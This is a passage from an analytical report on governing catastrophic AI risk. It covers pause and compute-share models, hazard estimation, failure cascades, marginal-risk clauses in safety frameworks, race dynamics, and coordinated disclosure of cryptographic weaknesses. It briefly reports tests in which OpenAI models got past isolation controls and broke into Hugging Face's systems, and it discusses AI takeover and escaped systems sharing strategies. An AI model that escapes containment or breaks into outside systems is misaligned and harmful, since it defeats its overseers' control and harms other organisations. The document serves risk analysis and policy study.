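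The lab also has to develop the final model within those 30 months. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and if it were half as productive as Gan assumes, the 17.2 months would become more than 34. The lab would then run out of time even if it did nothing but safety research, so it could not keep both promises under any rule. Keeping both might be possible only if productivity is at least 57% of the assumed level.

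Gan's solution is for the lab to put all its compute into safety research for a year, without advancing its models. By then its compute has quadrupled, so following the original 18-month path takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The lab keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the assumed productivity, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario.

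Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because services become so valuable afterwards. If development took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the loss would be 43%. The model also assumes that the lab's compute keeps doubling while it has no customers to help pay for it. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the lab could learn for 7.5 months instead of 12 and keep serving some customers during development. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

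Most of the reduction in risk comes from the safety research. The cap and the deadline guarantee little by themselves, since a risk of 4.92% a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. A limit on total hazard would control the probability directly, although the lab would still need time to learn how to meet it.

These figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements. Gan took the 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the one-year lead from the group's worked example. To estimate how productive safety research is, he assumed that a 12-month pause caused the fall from 75% to 40%, which is his own interpretation. He notes that other forecasts are much lower, with median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The 57-fold cut would stay the same with a lower starting risk only because he would lower the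 cap in proportion.

### The cost of delay

The main argument against slowing down is that advanced AI could save many lives. Amodei believes it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. Even if advanced AI would prevent every death, delaying it by a month would lead to at most 5 million additional deaths, or about 0.06% of the world's population. If only people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points.

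Gan's model gives a way to estimate that reduction. The hazard that a short pause removes, per month, is

learning per month × hazard still ahead − hazard of the current model

At the start of the full-speed path, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the 75% risk by about 3 points. If the full-speed risk were 5% and safety research were equally productive, the reduction would be about 0.4 points. Both reductions are well above 0.06, so the case for a short, early delay depends on safety research being productive, but not on the full-speed risk being as high as 75%.

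Longer delays are harder to justify. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends an international plan that postpones superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. By the same calculation, a ten-year delay could mean up to 600 million lives lost, or 7.5% of the population. Even eliminating the risk would not make up for that loss if the risk at full speed were 5%, but it easily could if the risk were 75%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay, because extinction would prevent them from living. The calculation also leaves out the value of what people might learn before an irreversible step.

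Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* studies the question for people who are already alive. As Gan describes it, the paper similarly weighs safety gains against the danger of waiting. One reason it gives not to pause too early is that stronger models can make safety research more productive. It also warns that a pause can backfire if computing power builds up in the meantime and progress afterwards is very fast.

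Gan tested the argument about timing with a 12-month pause. If safety research stays equally productive, pausing at the start is best. If it becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to start is after about nine months, but this lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%. By the 16th month, however, even a short pause at the usual level of safety research adds risk, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future hazard left to reduce.

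If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing AI development would make people less safe. In Gan's scenario, minimum compute shares that delay the final model by a year would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A long delay before companies may use new models for research would raise it by 16.8 percentage points, because it adds time when models are most dangerous. The AI Futures Project wants extra time at that stage because stronger models could help with safety. Whether the extra time reduces risk depends on how much safety research achieves.

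### Estimating a monthly hazard

A risk cap requires someone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. The AI Futures Project proposes giving several outside assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each would forecast the risk the company poses over a set period, and the government would use a weighted average of the forecasts. This goes well beyond current practice, since METR's assessment of several leading companies gave no numerical estimates.

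The assessors would first have to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. A billion deaths would be unmistakable, but governments might have lost the power to intervene long before then. A more useful sign is that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, though people may disagree about whether this means control is lost for good.

Eighteen months without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the hazard is low. The chance of such a period is 84% if the hazard is 1% a month and 41% if it is 5%, so it is only about twice as likely at the lower rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the hazard is below 1% a month would take about 300 months (25 years) without a catastrophe, and the models would have to stay the same throughout.

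Assessors could count near misses instead, such as AI agents that attack outside systems during a test. If there are two a month, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the hazard is 1% a month. Assessors can observe the incidents, but they have to judge how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. If the true figure were 1 in 20, the hazard would be 10% a month.

Whether a company passes can also depend on how the estimates are combined. If three assessors estimate the monthly hazard at 0.1%, 0.8% and 10%, the average is about 3.6%, well above a 1% cap, but the median is 0.8%, which is below it. Using the median would prevent one very worried assessor from halting a company, but the government would then ignore that assessor even if the warning were correct.

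Compute shares are easier to check than a risk cap, but they control the schedule and leave the risk uncertain. Under a risk cap, the schedule is uncertain because it depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the cap falls 12 months behind if safety research is as productive as assumed, but 25 months behind if it is half as productive. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with the simpler limits and moving towards a risk cap as governments and assessors gain experience.

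## Risk that spreads across organisations

A limit on one company's risk can leave out harm that starts there and spreads to other organisations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes security tests in which the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. An assessor estimating total risk has to consider how failures spread and how companies react to one another.

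### Cascades

Suppose each failure causes *m* others on average. The first failure leads to *m* more, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

The total is 10 when *m* is 0.9 and 100 when *m* is 0.99, so a small change in how easily failures spread can multiply the harm. If each organisation has ten close partners and its failure brings down each of them 9% of the time, *m* is 0.9. If the 9% rises to 9.9%, *m* becomes 0.99 and the expected harm grows tenfold. An organisation that reviewed its own links would see a rise of less than one percentage point and could reasonably call it minor.

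A company that searches only for its own faults would also overlook most of the danger to itself, because when *m* is 0.99, 99 of every 100 failures come from another organisation.

Experience can be misleading too, because most cascades are small. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of cascades stop at the first failure when *m* is 0.9, and only about 2% involve more than 100 organisations. Years of small incidents therefore don't rule out a serious risk of a large one. Once *m* passes 1, some cascades grow until they run out of organisations to hit, and at 1.1 about 18% do.

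The formula assumes a large network of similar organisations. It is less reliable when thousands of companies depend on one cloud provider, because that provider's failure would do far more damage than an average organisation's.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) argues that early research on catastrophes focused on hazards, such as asteroids, and neglected how society would respond to them. It reviews work that attributes modern crises to three trends: more human activity, more connections and less diversity. In terms of the formula, more connections let a failure spread to more places, and less diversity means that the same fault disables more of them. But connections can also bring help, so cutting them does not always reduce *m*.

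Interacting AI systems could create risks that testing each system alone would not reveal. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI agents trade electricity on a power grid. The agents start to copy one another, which makes prices swing, even though each agent may be doing the job its owner gave it. The scenario shows how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is.

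### Stress tests for a whole system

Financial regulators have the most experience of testing many organisations against the same shock. Their ordinary stress tests assess each bank separately. Suppose ten banks each have capital of 8 and must keep at least 5. The recession in the test costs each bank 2, which leaves 6, so they all pass. But if all ten respond by selling the same bonds, the price falls, and each may lose another 2. That would leave them all with 4, below the minimum, even though every individual test was correct.

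The Bank of England tried to capture such reactions in an exercise it completed in 2024. It asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how each would respond to the same hypothetical market shock, then compared the answers. Some funds expected to borrow from banks that did not plan to lend to them. Neither the funds nor the banks could have found this problem by assessing only themselves.

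Governments could run a similar exercise for AI. They could ask developers, cloud companies and security firms how they would respond to the theft of a leading model's weights, then check whether several were counting on the same experts or spare computers. The exercise can expose conflicting plans, but it covers only the chosen scenario and does not estimate its probability.

### Warning signs of a tipping point

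Some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping threshold. Ecologists and climate scientists look for this slowing in records of past fluctuations. In the simplest model, a measurement's distance from its normal level, *x*, changes according to

next x = a × x + new shock

where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains after one period. The variance of *x*, a measure of how widely it swings, is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − *a*². It is 1.3 times the shocks' own variance when *a* is 0.5, 5.3 times when *a* is 0.9 and 50 times when *a* is 0.99. Wider swings that take longer to fade are therefore a possible warning.

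The method has worked in at least one real ecosystem. American ecologists gradually added predatory fish to a lake to change its food web and detected warning signals more than a year before the change was complete.

However, these warning signs have serious limits. A large enough shock can push a system past its threshold without any slowing beforehand. Wider swings may also be a false alarm, caused only by bigger shocks. Analysts need a long record of a system that otherwise stays much the same, and even from a clear signal they cannot tell how far away the threshold is. Such a record would be hard to get for AI, because companies replace their models within months and people keep finding new uses for them. Warning signs may be more useful for slower systems that AI affects, such as financial markets.

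### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Many discussions of AI catastrophe assume one overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms, such as misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, gradually weaken institutions and people's trust in them. Eventually, a modest shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

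This could happen even if no single year looked alarming. Suppose that each year AI adds 2 points of damage to institutions and people repair a tenth of the existing damage. The damage levels off at 20 points. If AI then adds 3 points a year, the damage rises towards 30, by no more than one point a year, and passes a tipping threshold at 25 in the seventh year.

The main reply to the hypothesis is that societies repair damage. In the example, if people repaired 15% of the accumulated damage each year, the same 3 points of new damage a year would level off at 20 and the collapse would not happen. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely an accumulative catastrophe is and leaves open how to find the critical thresholds. But the argument is a good reason not to treat "social" and "existential" risks as separate subjects. The monthly hazard rates in proposals for slowing AI mostly describe a decisive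 event. An assessor who estimates only the chance of a takeover this month may miss harm that weakens society's ability to survive a later shock.

### Adding up separate risks

Companies can also create a large total risk without any failure spreading. If five companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe a month, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year is

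1 − 0.99⁵ˣ¹² ≈ 45%

The risk from one company alone is about 11%. To keep the combined risk at that level, each of the five companies would have to stay below about 0.2% a month, and that limit would be lower still if a sixth company joined.

Companies may use similar training methods and rely on the same outside evaluators, so one undiscovered flaw could affect them all. If half of each company's risk comes from a shared cause, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 45% to about 30%. In the extreme case, where all five companies suffer a catastrophe in the same month or none does, it falls to 11%.

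That calculation counts only whether at least one company fails. If companies whose defences still work could contain a dangerous system that escaped from a competitor, a catastrophe would require all five to fail in the same month. With an independent 1% monthly risk at each company, this would happen about once in 10 billion months. With half of that risk shared, it would happen about once in 200 months, which is a 6% chance per year. An assessor therefore needs to know what the companies have in common and whether one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

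Escaped AI systems might also make one another more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) suggests that these systems could exchange code and strategies. In that case, even the sum of the separate risks would understate the total risk.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Some companies reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

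The most detailed clause, in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The clause may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

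Meta's 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would count as critical. Stelling and colleagues similarly criticised Microsoft's framework for comparing the company's models with openly available ones, which makes its assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

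The usual justification is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use a competitor's model. They are also expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A company that pays this while its rivals do not may fall behind without making anyone safer.

Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive but show how much it assumes:

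- Attackers must know that the competitor's model is dangerous, and be able to switch to it easily.
- The two models together must be no more useful to them than either one alone.
- The company must judge the competitor's abilities and safeguards correctly, although Anthropic was unsure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model.

The argument fails for accidents even if all of this is true. If a type of model harms one user in a million, a second company that offers it to another 100 million people can expect to harm 100 more, whatever its competitor did first.

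Small increases in risk also accumulate. Suppose a company may release any model that raises total risk by no more than 5%. If five companies each release four models in a year, total risk could rise to 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, times its starting level, even though every company kept to the limit. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023, would reveal the increase. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers choose between fixed historical standards and marginal risk, which is the risk each new model adds. But under a fixed baseline, the company with the twentieth model might have to stop even though the previous nineteen models caused most of the rise.

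Releases of model weights raise the same issue. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the strictest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter checks for those well below. This saves effort, but the best closed models keep improving, so a model with the same abilities might receive the strictest checks one year and the lightest a few years later. The framework acknowledges that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm could follow.

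The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's share of the risk should be between a tenth and a third of the total. If the total risk of extinction is far too high, a tenth of it probably is too.

Courts have faced a similar argument about asbestos. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who worked at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a harm they all helped to cause.

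Anthropic used to have a clause that might have let it lower its safeguards. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits the company to following its own industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers do the same. Such a promise can help careful companies coordinate, but it has little effect while each is waiting for the others.

### One mistaken judgement is enough

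More actors can mean more danger even if all of them are careful and none is competing. Suppose five companies could each take a step that is in fact dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In 2016, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic person ends up making the decision, and is more likely than the others to be wrong.

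A company that knows about the problem should demand stronger evidence than it would if acting alone. To keep the chance that anyone wrongly proceeds at 10%, each company's own error rate would have to fall to about 2%. Another remedy is to require majority agreement before anyone proceeds. Three of the five would then have to make the same mistake for a company to proceed wrongly, which happens less than 1% of the time.

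Shared errors weaken this remedy. If all five rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, and a vote will not help. A majority rule can also block a step that is safe and useful, so it is easiest to justify when the step is irreversible and delay does little harm.

### A race that catastrophe may not stop

Companies may also go ahead when they know the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who race to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe, and the players share a prize *V*, of which the loser gets a fraction *S*. Otherwise, both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are

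leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from the catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is above I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large *D* is.

Suppose the system is safe 90% of the time, deployment costs 1, the prize is 10, the loser gets nothing and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. The expected loss is 2 for the leader and 10 for the follower, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 1.1 to 12.2. If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the region would extend to about 112. In this model, a worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which racing is self-destructive, without slowing the race.

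This result depends heavily on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If both held back in the example, each would get 0, which is better than −2. Suppose a player who holds back thinks the rival will deploy with probability *q*, and that otherwise nobody will. That player expects to lose 10*q* on average, so holding back is better than deploying as long as *q* is below 20%. If the loss from the catastrophe were 1,000, holding back would be better for any *q* below 92%. In this version, a larger shared catastrophe does deter deployment, unless the players are nearly certain that someone else will cause it.

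Tan limits the new model to races already under way, and acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar result for players who can still choose whether to race. In practice, companies need a way to learn, and trust, that their rivals have stopped, so verification is more valuable than further warnings about how bad the catastrophe would be.

The race gets worse when a player is confident that its own system is safer. In the example, if a player believes its system is 90% safe and its rival's only 80%, leading prevents an expected loss of 10. The player would then deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both rivals may believe their own system is safer, although at least one must be wrong. Tan links the result to the unilateralist's curse, but that problem can arise without rivalry.

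Tan's two proposed remedies are to make the winner liable for the damage and to share the prize. In the example, the loser would need at least about 48% of the prize, close to an equal split, for the suicide region to disappear. Liability would have to reach twice the cost of the catastrophe to each player. No company could pay that, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan replies that the threat can still deter companies, since they cannot tell in advance whether a failure will be survivable. But a company that can lose no more than its assets will still give too little weight to the largest disasters.

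### Experiments with an uncertain threshold

Agreement may be easier when everyone knows where the danger begins. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put students in groups of ten and let each member pay into a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a large sum. Members could announce non-binding pledges first.

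When the students knew the threshold was 150 units, most groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 units, contributions fell sharply and the groups almost always failed to prevent the loss.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a unit costs €1 and missing the threshold costs each of the group's ten members €15. If the group is one unit short of a known threshold, a member who pays for that unit avoids a €15 loss. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere across a range of 100 units, one more unit lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the payer and €1.50 to the group, so buying the unit benefits the group but not the payer. Paying makes sense for an individual only if the range is narrower than 15 units.

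Barrett and Dannenberg found such a dividing line in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), which varied the width of the range. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. Reducing uncertainty may therefore not improve cooperation until the remaining uncertainty is quite small. The early-warning signals described above are unlikely to be that precise, and for AI nobody can say what units the threshold should be in.

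Students playing for a few euros are only a rough guide to how governments and companies behave, because governments and companies deal with one another for years and can inspect and punish. But the experiments made cooperation easier in one respect, because everyone knew that a threshold existed. People who disagree about whether AI has such a threshold have even less reason to contribute to prevention.

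### Common rules, totals and shared data

One response is to replace the unknown tipping threshold with a known limit that everyone must respect. Anterola and colleagues, who tried to express company thresholds as expected harm, want a common minimum standard that outsiders can audit, with companies free to set stricter limits. They cite a METR survey of twelve company policies, nine of which had capability thresholds and eight of which had conditions for halting development.

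Agreement would be easier on some thresholds than on others. Anterola and colleagues think Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks and the lower of OpenAI's two describe roughly the same harm, but Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no threshold for them. Without a common minimum, a company with weak thresholds can appear as careful as its competitors and pressure them to relax theirs.

Anthropic has hoped that companies would compete to be safer. *Don't rely on a race to the top* argues in reply that Meta took 17 months to publish a safety framework after Anthropic did, and that somebody also has to raise the minimum standard. The objection is fair, because one careless company can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are.

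A common minimum has limits. In the experiments, missing the threshold brought an automatic loss, whereas a company that breaks a rule loses something only if somebody enforces it. If every company uses the same test, an ability that the test misses will also go unnoticed at all of them. Regulators could reduce this danger by requiring additional tests that differ between companies. Finally, five companies that each carry the maximum permitted risk of 1% a month still have a combined risk of 45% over a year.

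Somebody therefore has to add up the risk across companies. A regulator could set a limit for the whole industry, estimate how much risk the companies share, and divide the rest among them. It would need access to every company's evidence and the power to refuse a release that looks harmless by itself. It would also have to decide how much of the limit to reserve for newcomers. Companies could not easily do this among themselves, because an agreement to delay products may break competition law. Anthropic's policy says that third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and whether those arguments are good enough, but it does not give them an industry-wide limit to enforce.

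National regulators would have a similar problem. If three governments each allowed their own companies a total risk of 1% a month, the world would face about 3% a month. Risk estimates for AI are too uncertain to support a precise allocation, but even a rough estimate of the total would be useful, because at present a series of individually acceptable decisions can raise it without anyone noticing.

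Sharing incident data is probably the easiest of these remedies to start with. If a dangerous type of failure occurs once in 50 months at an average company, one company has a 22% chance of seeing it within a year, while five companies that pool their reports have a 70% chance. The reports would also show how often one company's failure affected another, which is needed to estimate *m*.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and in most cases the aviation regulator does not use the reports to punish them. AI companies have reasons not to share incident reports, since a report may reveal trade secrets, invite a lawsuit or show attackers a weakness. A trusted body could receive the details and publish only the lessons. Even if companies reported every incident, the reports would reveal little about a kind of catastrophe that does not also happen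 on a smaller scale.

### A discovery that nobody can take back

In December 2026, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated over mathematical weaknesses they had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026). Publishing an attack is irreversible because nobody can make others forget it. The unilateralist's curse also applies, since either company could publish alone.

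The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, supported the call in a joint statement, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026).

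Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI issued their own statement confirming their part. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of in several years.

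By contrast, Anthropic had published its findings in an earlier case. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. The attacks did not affect any system in use, so publication gave attackers little to exploit, and it let other researchers check and build on the work. Keeping only the more dangerous findings secret is consistent with treating irreversible harm separately.

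Partial disclosure has drawbacks. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that the vague warnings had left people unsure what was at risk. Experts found no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly. Attackers could also learn from the announcement that there was something to find. But without any warning, few organisations would have had a reason to hurry.

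Secrecy can only delay wider discovery, because two companies found weaknesses separately and others may follow. If five more groups were looking, and each had a 2% chance of success a month, there would be a 45% chance that at least one would succeed within six months. The delay is useful only if organisations replace the weak cryptography in the meantime. Even then, if the weaknesses affect message encryption, attackers who have already stored copies of encrypted messages may be able to read them later.

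Coordination was easier here than it would be in a race to build more powerful AI, because the replacement standards already existed, both companies needed secure systems themselves, and neither had to give up its lead to stay silent. They would have to give up much more under an agreement to stop training a dangerous model, and they would have no ready-made replacement for it.
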